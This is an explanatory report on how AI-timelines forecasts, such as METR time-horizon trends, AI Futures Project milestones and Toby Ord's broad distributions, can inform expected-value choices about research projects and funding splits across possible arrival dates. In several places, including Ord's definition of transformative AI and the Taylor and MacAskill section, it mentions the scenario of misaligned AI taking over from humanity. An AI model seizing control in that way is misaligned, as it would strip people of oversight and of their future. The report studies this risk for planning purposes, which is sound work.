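# Using AI-timelines forecasts to set research and funding priorities when the arrival date is uncertain

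## What is an AI-timelines forecast, and what do current forecasts say?

An AI-timelines forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of capability or have a specified effect on the world. The most useful forecasts give probabilities for a range of years, such as a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. Foundations, research groups and individuals who work on the risks and benefits of advanced AI use these forecasts to decide what to work on, how fast to spend their money and whether to start a ten-year project. The arrival date, when the forecast event happens, serves as a deadline for them because much of their work has to take effect before then.

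Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Informed forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different events.

### The events people forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters define the threshold differently, and the term gets harder to use as AI systems approach it. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (Forethought, March 2026), cites an article in *Nature* that already counted the best current systems as AGI. Ord uses a higher threshold and forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because a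 plan should pay off before the world changes that much, since anything that matures afterwards will probably meet severe disruption.

Other forecasters use milestones inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses one called the Automated Coder, which is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a later milestone for all of AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI milestone comes later still and requires AI to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. Another common forecasting question is when AI could replace 99% of today's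 fully remote jobs.

Forecasters disagree about how much time will separate these events, so a date for one cannot be converted into a date for another by adding a fixed number of years. Someone may expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 and still expect mass unemployment in the 2040s, because laws, factories and customers' habits change slowly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects AI that can do AI research to build better AI, so that the later milestones follow quickly. A forecaster who doubts this feedback loop will expect a longer gap.

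Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development at the fastest pace technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Its members had not been consistent about this before. A funder who thinks a pause or a strict law is fairly likely should therefore plan on somewhat later dates than the group publishes, even if they fully agree with its technical analysis.

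### Reading a probability distribution

A probability distribution over years gives the probability a forecaster assigns to arrival in each year. Ord's example is the distribution Daniel Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, and many people regard him as a leading voice for early arrival.

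His distribution peaked in 2028, the single most likely year (the mode), but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before the interval and a 10% chance after it. The distribution is skewed right because the early dates all fall between the present and the peak, while the late dates spread over decades, which makes the median later than the mode.

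Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential term. It implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for it would have a nearly two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is broader. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. Someone who warns that the world could change within a few years and someone who says 10 to 20 years is more likely can both be right under such a distribution.

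Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold broad timelines, which spread substantial probability over both early and late years. He argues that smart, informed people from several fields disagree about timelines, and that anyone who adopts a narrow range assumes they see more clearly than most of those people. This is a good argument for an outsider with no special evidence, but it is no help in deciding how far to revise a forecast when new evidence appears, and a good deal appeared in late 2026.

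Discussions of how to act on these forecasts often refer to the expected value of a choice, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A project that would do 10 units of good if the forecast AI arrives after 2035, and none otherwise, has an expected value of 6 units for someone who puts the chance of arrival after 2035 at 60%.

Work has diminishing returns when each additional dollar or hour achieves less than the one before. For example, the first researchers on a neglected problem can take the most promising questions, leaving less promising ones for researchers who join later.

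### How forecasters get their numbers

The simplest method is to ask experts. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers were about 30% sooner in the second survey than in the first, a large change for one year. On Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time, and the platform combines it with everyone else's.

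A third approach extends a measured trend. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and find the time at which it crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can stand in for an employee for two hours.

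In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, in November 2027.

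To turn this trend into an arrival date, a forecaster must also choose what length of horizon counts as arrival. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would put arrival in the autumn of 2028, after a little over six doublings, and a horizon of ten working years would put it twelve months later. Forecasters can't settle this choice by measurement, and METR (2026) warned in January that speculation about horizons of months or years is fraught, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people.

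Outside analysts have tested the curve in other ways. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, adjusted the human times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that no tester had finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Part of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore relatively easy to achieve, since going from 3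 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

The larger worry is that test tasks may not resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On this kind of work, the 50% horizon is at most about three hours, roughly one-ninth of METR's figure.

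How much the ninefold gap matters depends on how fast horizons on real work grow. If they also doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would delay arrival by less than a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that they grow far more slowly. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success lagged well behind the extrapolations between June and October. Four months at one company is a short record, and the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March, which does not look like stagnation. But Naam is right to focus on growth rates, because a persistent difference in them would push arrival back by years.

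Structured models, the last of the main methods, break the problem into parts and estimate each one. The AI Futures Project published a simple version in its August 2026 update. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift was 2. He judged that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, taken at face value, imply a doubling time of only about two months. The group lengthens this to about three and a half months, because the latest survey followed a model that was above the company's long-term trend. The same calculation then gives late 2027.

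The group also ran its full model on two other inputs, METR's time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three versions gave similar dates. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three versions and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

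### The forecasts in December 2026

Three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues moved those dates earlier. On November 5, METR had published the findings of four researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of so large a factor by November was less than 4%.

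| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
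| Metaculus community, in Forethought | AGI | Reported March 2026 | About 5 years away on average |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | March 2026 | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | Reported March 2026 | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers, in Forethought | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2023 survey | 80% interval from years to centuries |

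Only the forecasts in the first three rows take METR's findings into account, and the survey is three years old. The top and bottom of the table therefore differ partly because people answered at different times. The second row can be compared fairly with Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, because the event is defined in almost the same words. He gave it a 27% chance by 2028 in that distribution, and he and his colleagues now give it between 35% and 65% before 2028 begins.

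The evidence behind this shift is serious but limited. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. According to Mother Jones, the prevailing view even among AI safety researchers is that the most extreme risks are a few years away, not months.

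The track record of recent forecasts still gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters over the previous 18 months had expected too little progress. A reasonable reader of this evidence would put much more probability on 2027 and 2028 than they did in the spring, but would still keep a substantial share for the 2030s and beyond.

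Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, observed in a 2025 essay that "long" timelines had become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation might take that long. Those with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years, and perhaps not even this century, so they thought such work premature. Erdil's median of 2045, the latest in the table, is 19 years away and would have counted as short under the old usage.

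## How does an uncertain date enter a decision?

A project's value depends on when AI arrives. A training programme for safety researchers that opens in 2027 does little good if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and perhaps a great deal if it arrives in 2040. To value such a project today, a planner can divide the future into periods and estimate what the project would achieve if arrival fell in each one. The project's expected value is the sum of those estimates, each weighted by the probability of its period:

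value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability that arrival falls in a period, and each v is what the project achieves if it does. The values of p come from a timelines forecast, and the values of v come from knowledge of the project. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, separates the same two factors. It calls the second leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if arrival falls in a given period, however likely that period is. Keeping the factors separate prevents a common confusion, because someone who says "we should plan for 2028" may think 2028 is likely, or may think it unlikely but believe that work done now would matter unusually much if arrival came then. People disagree about why leverage might differ between early and late arrival, but the sum works whichever side is right.

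The forecast also has to be for the event that ends the project's usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several candidates, including when AI takes over AI research and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A campaign for an international treaty could stay useful until the point of no return, while a technical research programme might lose most of its value earlier, once AI systems could redo the work in a week.

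### Projects that must finish in time

Some projects achieve almost nothing until they are complete. For these, v is zero if arrival comes before the work takes effect and equals the project's full value if arrival comes later. The expected-value sum therefore reduces to the full value multiplied by the chance that arrival comes after the payoff delay, which is the time from the start of the project until it has most of its effect.

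In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses his own forecast to consider whether to write another book. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, he thought for some time that the critical period was too close for that. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait a year or more for its effect to build. But Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He concluded that he had overrated the argument against writing one.

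A forecaster who expects earlier arrival gets a larger discount. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, almost five years away, so on his forecast the same book kept about half its value. Ord accepted a discount of that size in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He argued that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this would hardly matter if it could otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. The arithmetic is right, but few people can know in advance that their project is 10 times better than the next one.

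A slower project can be worth choosing if it is a few times better than a faster one. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the chance that arrival comes after January 2029 is 72%, falling to 37% for January 2033 and 24% for January 2037. A project that takes effect at the start of 2033 must therefore be about twice as good as one that takes effect at the start of 2029 to have the same expected value, and a project that takes effect at the start of 2037 must be three times as good. Similarly, a project due in January 2029 loses about half its expected value if it runs four years late. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

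This discount is crude because it gives a project no credit for what it achieves before it is finished, such as the useful papers a doctoral student may publish years before completing a thesis. It also ignores how crowded the field will be. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, so direct work done today gets an extra multiplier, which he thinks in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late. A book that keeps 80% of its value after the discount is still worth considering, but its author would have to compare it with what they could do this year, while few others are working on the problem.

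### Why one date is not enough

The essay *Timelines to what?* considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. If a year of entry-level work counts as one unit and work after arrival is worth nothing, the student forgoes two units during the degree and then adds 0.4 units a year, so the degree comes out ahead only if arrival comes after the end of 2033.

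One way to decide is to assume that AI arrives on the median date. If that is December 2030, the student gets two years of extra effectiveness but ends up 1.2 units behind. The degree would then have to double their effectiveness to be worth taking.

Ord's whole distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If arrival is equally likely at any time within a term, the degree leads to an average loss of 1 unit for arrival in the current term and 1.2 in the next, then an average gain of 0.4 in the third term and 1.2 after that. Weighted by those chances, the overall result is a loss of 0.36 units, less than a third of the loss at the median date. The degree would be worthwhile if it increased effectiveness by about 51% instead of 40%. A student who looked only at the median would reject many degrees that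 they should take.

Planning around a single date can also lead to choosing the wrong option. The payoffs in the following table are invented. Both projects cost the same and start in early 2026, around the time of Kokotajlo's forecast. Option A is ready in two years and is designed around today's AI companies and technology, so it loses value as the world changes. Ord points out that the leading companies could well be different by 2035. Option B takes six years and builds something that keeps growing, such as a new research field. Each payoff is an average over the whole period, including cases where AI arrives before the project is ready.

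| When arrival falls | Probability | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 6 | 2 |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 4 | 15 |
| Later | 24% | 3 | 25 |
| Expected value | | 6.14 | 8.65 |

A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would compare 6 with 2 and choose A. Planning on the median date gives the same answer because it falls in the same term. But B has the higher expected value, 8.65 to 6.14. Ord calls it a mistake to act as if the most likely term were certain, because this gives up both the chance to hedge against early arrival and the chance to benefit from a late one. In this example, missing the benefit of a late arrival is the larger loss.

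Arrival after January 2037 has only a 24% probability but accounts for 6 of B's 8.65 units of expected value, or 69%. *Timelines to what?* proposes that planners look at a distribution weighted in this way, by how much each period matters to the decision as well as how likely it is, and calls it the DIAL distribution ("Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage"). Someone replying to *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise complains that people plan too much around a median year.

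B's lead depends on its last payoff, which is the hardest number in the table to estimate because "later" runs from 2037 to beyond 2050. B falls behind A if that payoff is below about 14.5. It also falls behind if it has more than a 29% chance of failing completely and A has none, and an attempt to found a new research field could easily be that risky. Anyone using this method for a real choice should try several values for the late payoffs before trusting the total.

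### Dividing a budget

Most funders can support both options and face diminishing returns on each, so putting all the money into the option with the higher expected value is usually a mistake. For example, if what an option achieves rises with the square root of its share of the budget, a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole budget would.

At the best split, an extra dollar would do equally well in either option, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money between them. With square-root returns, this means each option's share is proportional to the square of its expected value. The squares of 6.14 and 8.65 are about 38 and 75, so A should get about one third of the budget and B about two thirds. This split is worth 10.6 units, compared with 8.65 for putting everything into B.

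Including both options in the budget matters more than the exact shares. An even split is worth 10.5 units, almost as much as the best split. A funder who planned only for the next presidential term would put 90% of the money into A, because the payoffs would be 6 and 2. Over the whole distribution, that budget is worth about 8.6 units, a fifth less than the best split.

Mowshowitz sets two tests for a plan: it should not depend on having time beyond 2027, and it should still work, or have a fallback, if AI has not arrived by the end of 2027. These tests suit a whole budget, but applied to each project separately they would rule out B, which achieves nothing if AI arrives in the current term and is still the better single choice. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for a decade. The town needs an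 evacuation plan in case it has only a year, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would take more than a year to finish.

Individuals find it harder to divide their effort, because half a medical degree or half a political career may be worth very little. Ord therefore recommends that each person specialise in the work they are best placed to do, while the community as a whole makes sure somebody is working on each plausible period. Anyone who takes on a project like B must accept a substantial chance that it comes to nothing. They may feel foolish if it does, but Ord points out that this does not mean the decision was wrong in expectation.

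### When the forecast changes

Kokotajlo's distribution was soon out of date. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its medians for the same event about 1.5 years earlier. In November Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

In the table, A becomes a better choice than B once the probability of arrival in the current term passes about 42%, if the probabilities of the other periods shrink in proportion. The November range spans that figure, and the current term also includes 2028, which adds to the probability. A funder choosing a single option might therefore have to switch. The change matters less to a funder who divides the budget. If the probability of arrival in the current term rose to 50% and the payoffs stayed the same, A's best share would rise from one third to about 60%, but a funder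 who kept the old split would lose less than 4% of the achievable value.

The November figures assume no deliberate slowdown, so a planner needs to adjust them before using them in the calculation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they find forecasts made on this assumption more informative than forecasts that try to guess how likely various slowdowns are. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but it leaves the planner to estimate the chance of a slowdown. For example, a planner might accept 50%, the middle of the November range, as the chance of arrival before 2028 without a slowdown, and put the chance of a serious slowdown at 25%. If they think arrival before 2028 has a 10% chance in that case, their overall probability is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

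The payoffs also depend on the starting date. If A started in December 2026 instead of early 2026, it would be ready in December 2028, a few weeks before the presidential term ends. Nearly all arrivals in the current term would come before A was ready, so its payoff of 10 for those arrivals would fall almost to zero. At a 50% chance of arrival in the current term, A's expected value would drop from 7.3 to about 2.3. B's would drop only from 6.0 to about 5.5, because arrivals in the current term added nothing to it. The shift towards early arrival would therefore favour A, the quicker project, only if A were already under way. For a planner starting today, it mainly strengthens the case for work that takes effect within months, which neither option in the table does.

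Small changes at the late end of a forecast can matter just as much. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the August update, had a model that gave a nearly 90% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 80%. That raised the probability of a later arrival from just over 10% to 20%, which roughly doubled the expected value of any project that is useful only in that case. Forecasters who publish only a median and an early date omit the probability needed to value such a project.

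### When the date does not matter

An option that is better than the alternatives in every period has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities are. For example, an option that yielded 12, 7, 16 and 26 across the four periods in the table would beat both A and B whenever AI arrived, so choosing among the three would not require a timelines forecast.

Real choices are seldom this easy, but the same comparison can still rule out some options. An option yielding 8, 5, 4 and 2 is never better than A and usually worse, so a funder can drop it without looking at a forecast. The date matters only for choosing among the remaining options, and only if a credible change in the forecast would alter their ranking. If a funder accepts the payoffs and the relative odds of the later periods, and is confident that the chance of arrival in the current term is below 30%, they can choose B over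 A without finding out whether that chance is 15% or 25%.

*Enough about AI timelines* recommends picking an intervention that is robust to timelines and spending more time calling political representatives. But a robust option need not be the best one in every period. Suppose a project yields 5 units whenever AI arrives. It ranks between A and B in every period, and its expected value of 5 is below both of theirs. Someone unwilling to put probabilities on the periods might still prefer it, but they would need a decision rule other than maximizing expected value. The reply that criticized the use of median years also rejects the post's claim that people already know what they need to know about timelines, and argues that a narrower forecast would improve several important decisions. It would improve the choice between A and B, since a difference of a few percentage points can change which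 is better.

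## Should effort be aimed at early or late arrival?

Early arrival can deserve a large share of today's effort even when it is unlikely, if work aimed at it does enough extra good. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives two simple models of this idea. At the time, almost everyone Cotton-Barratt knew of thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive late than early.

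"Soon" meant within 20 years, or before about 2035, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, but he put it roughly where he thought the best strategies diverged. If AI comes soon, researchers need to work on specific technical problems now, and may have to assume AI will take a particular form. If it comes later, there is time to recruit other people who will do most of the work, even if recruitment takes decades to produce results. Both models estimate how much good one extra unit of work, such as a researcher-year, would do on each problem.

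### Why scarce work is worth more

The value of an extra unit of effort is the probability that people will face the problem, multiplied by the amount that unit adds to their chance of solving it. The second number is harder to estimate because nobody knows how difficult the safety problem is.

Suppose solving a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Raising the total effort from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds one third to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 also adds one third, but takes ten times as many additional researcher-years. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort. The effect of one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1 divided by the total, so an extra year adds ten times as much to that chance when the total will be 100 as when it will be 1,000.

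The total covers everything anyone will do before AI arrives, including work that nobody has started yet. Early arrival leaves less time for others to contribute, so the total is smaller and each contribution counts for more. This is the neglectedness argument for aiming early. Cotton-Barratt also adjusts for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, since people have a better idea of what will help in the near future (Toby Ord had earlier called this nearsightedness). The full comparison is:

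early value ÷ late value = (p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)

Here p is the probability of each problem, n is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is the total resources it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources, which gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. They thought late arrival was four or five times as likely as early arrival, but by these estimates an extra unit of work was still about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival.

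### When work attracts more work

That calculation assumes work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. This is wrong for a young research field, where early papers attract students and donors. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes all future work grows out of past work. In that model, increasing the work done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher at every later date.

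With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 10,000. The length of time until arrival therefore drops out of the calculation. What matters is how large a percentage one extra unit adds now, and this depends on h, the amount of work people have already done on each problem:

early value ÷ late value = (p early ÷ p late) × (h late ÷ h early)

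The median guess was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this estimate, work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

Suppose a community can do 10 units of work before an early arrival date and another 90 before a late one. It puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, and work on one case is no use in the other. If all of the first 10 units go to early arrival, the last of them is still worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02, compared with 0.8 ÷ 90 = 0.009 for a unit spent on late arrival. The community should therefore put all of today's effort into early arrival, because it will still have plenty of time for the other work if AI arrives late. The same holds for any chance of early arrival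 above 10%.

Now suppose that one unit of capacity building today, such as training new researchers, produces 5 units of work before the late date. The best plan is then to spend 5.6 units on early arrival and 4.4 on capacity building. Capacity building is worth doing now only if each unit produces more than 2.25 units of later work.

Past growth rates fall on both sides of this figure. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum copy of the Forethought note discussed below, puts the annual growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, at 10–25%. At those rates, a community's resources would multiply by about 2 to 6 between 2027 and 2035. But some of that growth would have happened without extra recruitment, so the return on the recruitment itself is harder to know.

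### How far to trust the 2015 estimates

The colleagues' answers varied a great deal.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, early to late | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, late to early | 5 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to early | 5 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

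Replacing a single median with a different estimate can reverse either model's result. The lowest resource estimate, 1.4, lowers the first model's answer from 3.3 to 0.46, which makes late arrival the better target. In the second model, either of the two highest estimates of past work would make early arrival the better target. Cotton-Barratt concluded only weakly that the field should pay more attention to early arrival. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. This second conclusion depends much less on the exact guesses.

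The estimates are also eleven years old, and 2035 is no longer far off. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives roughly a 70% chance of arrival before 2035, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 0.22 to above 2. A boundary of January 2029 is more useful for someone planning now. The same distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival before then, so the ratio becomes 28 to 72, or 0.39.

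The other inputs have probably changed too. If people have now done twice as much work on early arrival as on late arrival, the second model gives 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.2, which favours late arrival by five to one. A planner can still use Cotton-Barratt's formulas, but with new numbers.

### Is success worth the same whenever AI arrives?

Cotton-Barratt's models assume that solving the safety problem is equally valuable whenever advanced AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill drop this assumption in Forethought's January 2026 note. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if people would go on to use advanced AI well, and the arrival date may affect whether they do.

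The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Governments use little AI at that point, no binding international agreement exists, and software improvements raise capabilities very fast. If it happens by the end of 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's front-runners. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI has been part of ordinary economic life for years by then, and capabilities probably rise more slowly once AI takes over the research.

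Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover

An example of trajectory impact is preventing a small group from using AI to seize a country. On the value scale used here, a future after an AI takeover is 0 and the best future people could achieve is 1.

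Each author estimated the value of a future without takeover by assigning probabilities to four things that have to go right. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that everything in the rows above it has gone right.

| What has to go right | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
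| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about the first row explains why the middle date does best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035, the risk of an American coup falls to 10% because institutions have more time to prepare, but China's chance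 of a decisive lead rises to 30%, so the total risk falls only to about 20%. For 2045, China's chance is 50%, and the total risk is higher than for 2027.

MacAskill's final values are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few people may have values that would lead to a near-best future. This doesn't affect which date to aim at, which depends only on the ratio between each person's values for the two dates. Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it there by at least 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

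The value for 2035 is 93% higher than the value for 2045 on Taylor's published figures, and 58% higher on MacAskill's. Taylor gives the product of the four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, but they multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%. The ranking of the three dates would not change.

Both authors had expected the latest date to look best, because AI arriving in 2027 seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds after working through the possible effects of a Chinese lead. They also acknowledged that they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model, or by repeating the exercise on another day. A planner should therefore treat the 29% and 54% as rough examples. A difference of that size would hardly matter to someone who could do several times more about early arrival, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues mostly thought the difference in total resources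 alone was fivefold or more.

### Why the advice depends on the role

The note recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can already do direct work aim at early arrival. Such people are scarce, and if AI automates its own research by 2027, there will be little time to train more. They also have unusual influence now because many work at or with the leading AI companies. According to the note, this plausibly lets them clear the 30–50% threshold.

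A researcher can change projects next week, but a funder with billions of dollars needs organisations that can absorb the money. With nine years to prepare, the funder can start those organisations, let them grow and pay for large projects. A slower rise in capabilities might also leave a period when AI systems can do skilled research under human control. A funder could then buy far more research than it could by hiring people. The note therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent a takeover aim at scenarios closer to 2035.

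American AI policy is an example of the problem. In *The Flood*, a commentary from July 2026, Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom care about AI safety, to become very rich when the companies go public. But only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington work on safety policy, and few could use the money. New donors might overload these groups and provoke a political backlash, or hold off and achieve little. Leicht wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. A funder who finds a good organisation that needs money now doesn't have this problem and could reasonably aim earlier than the note suggests.

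The third recommendation is that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing an AI takeover should aim their work at arrival around 2045. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and the authors think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, because more people will be working on safety and weaker AI systems will have had longer to help control stronger ones. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% for early arrival and 80% for late arrival, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case.

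It is less clear whether people could make the same improvement later. They would understand the problems better and have more resources, but AI safety specialists would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI, especially if governments or Chinese companies had taken the lead. The paper calls this recommendation tentative, and it is the weakest of the three because it depends on these effects roughly cancelling out.

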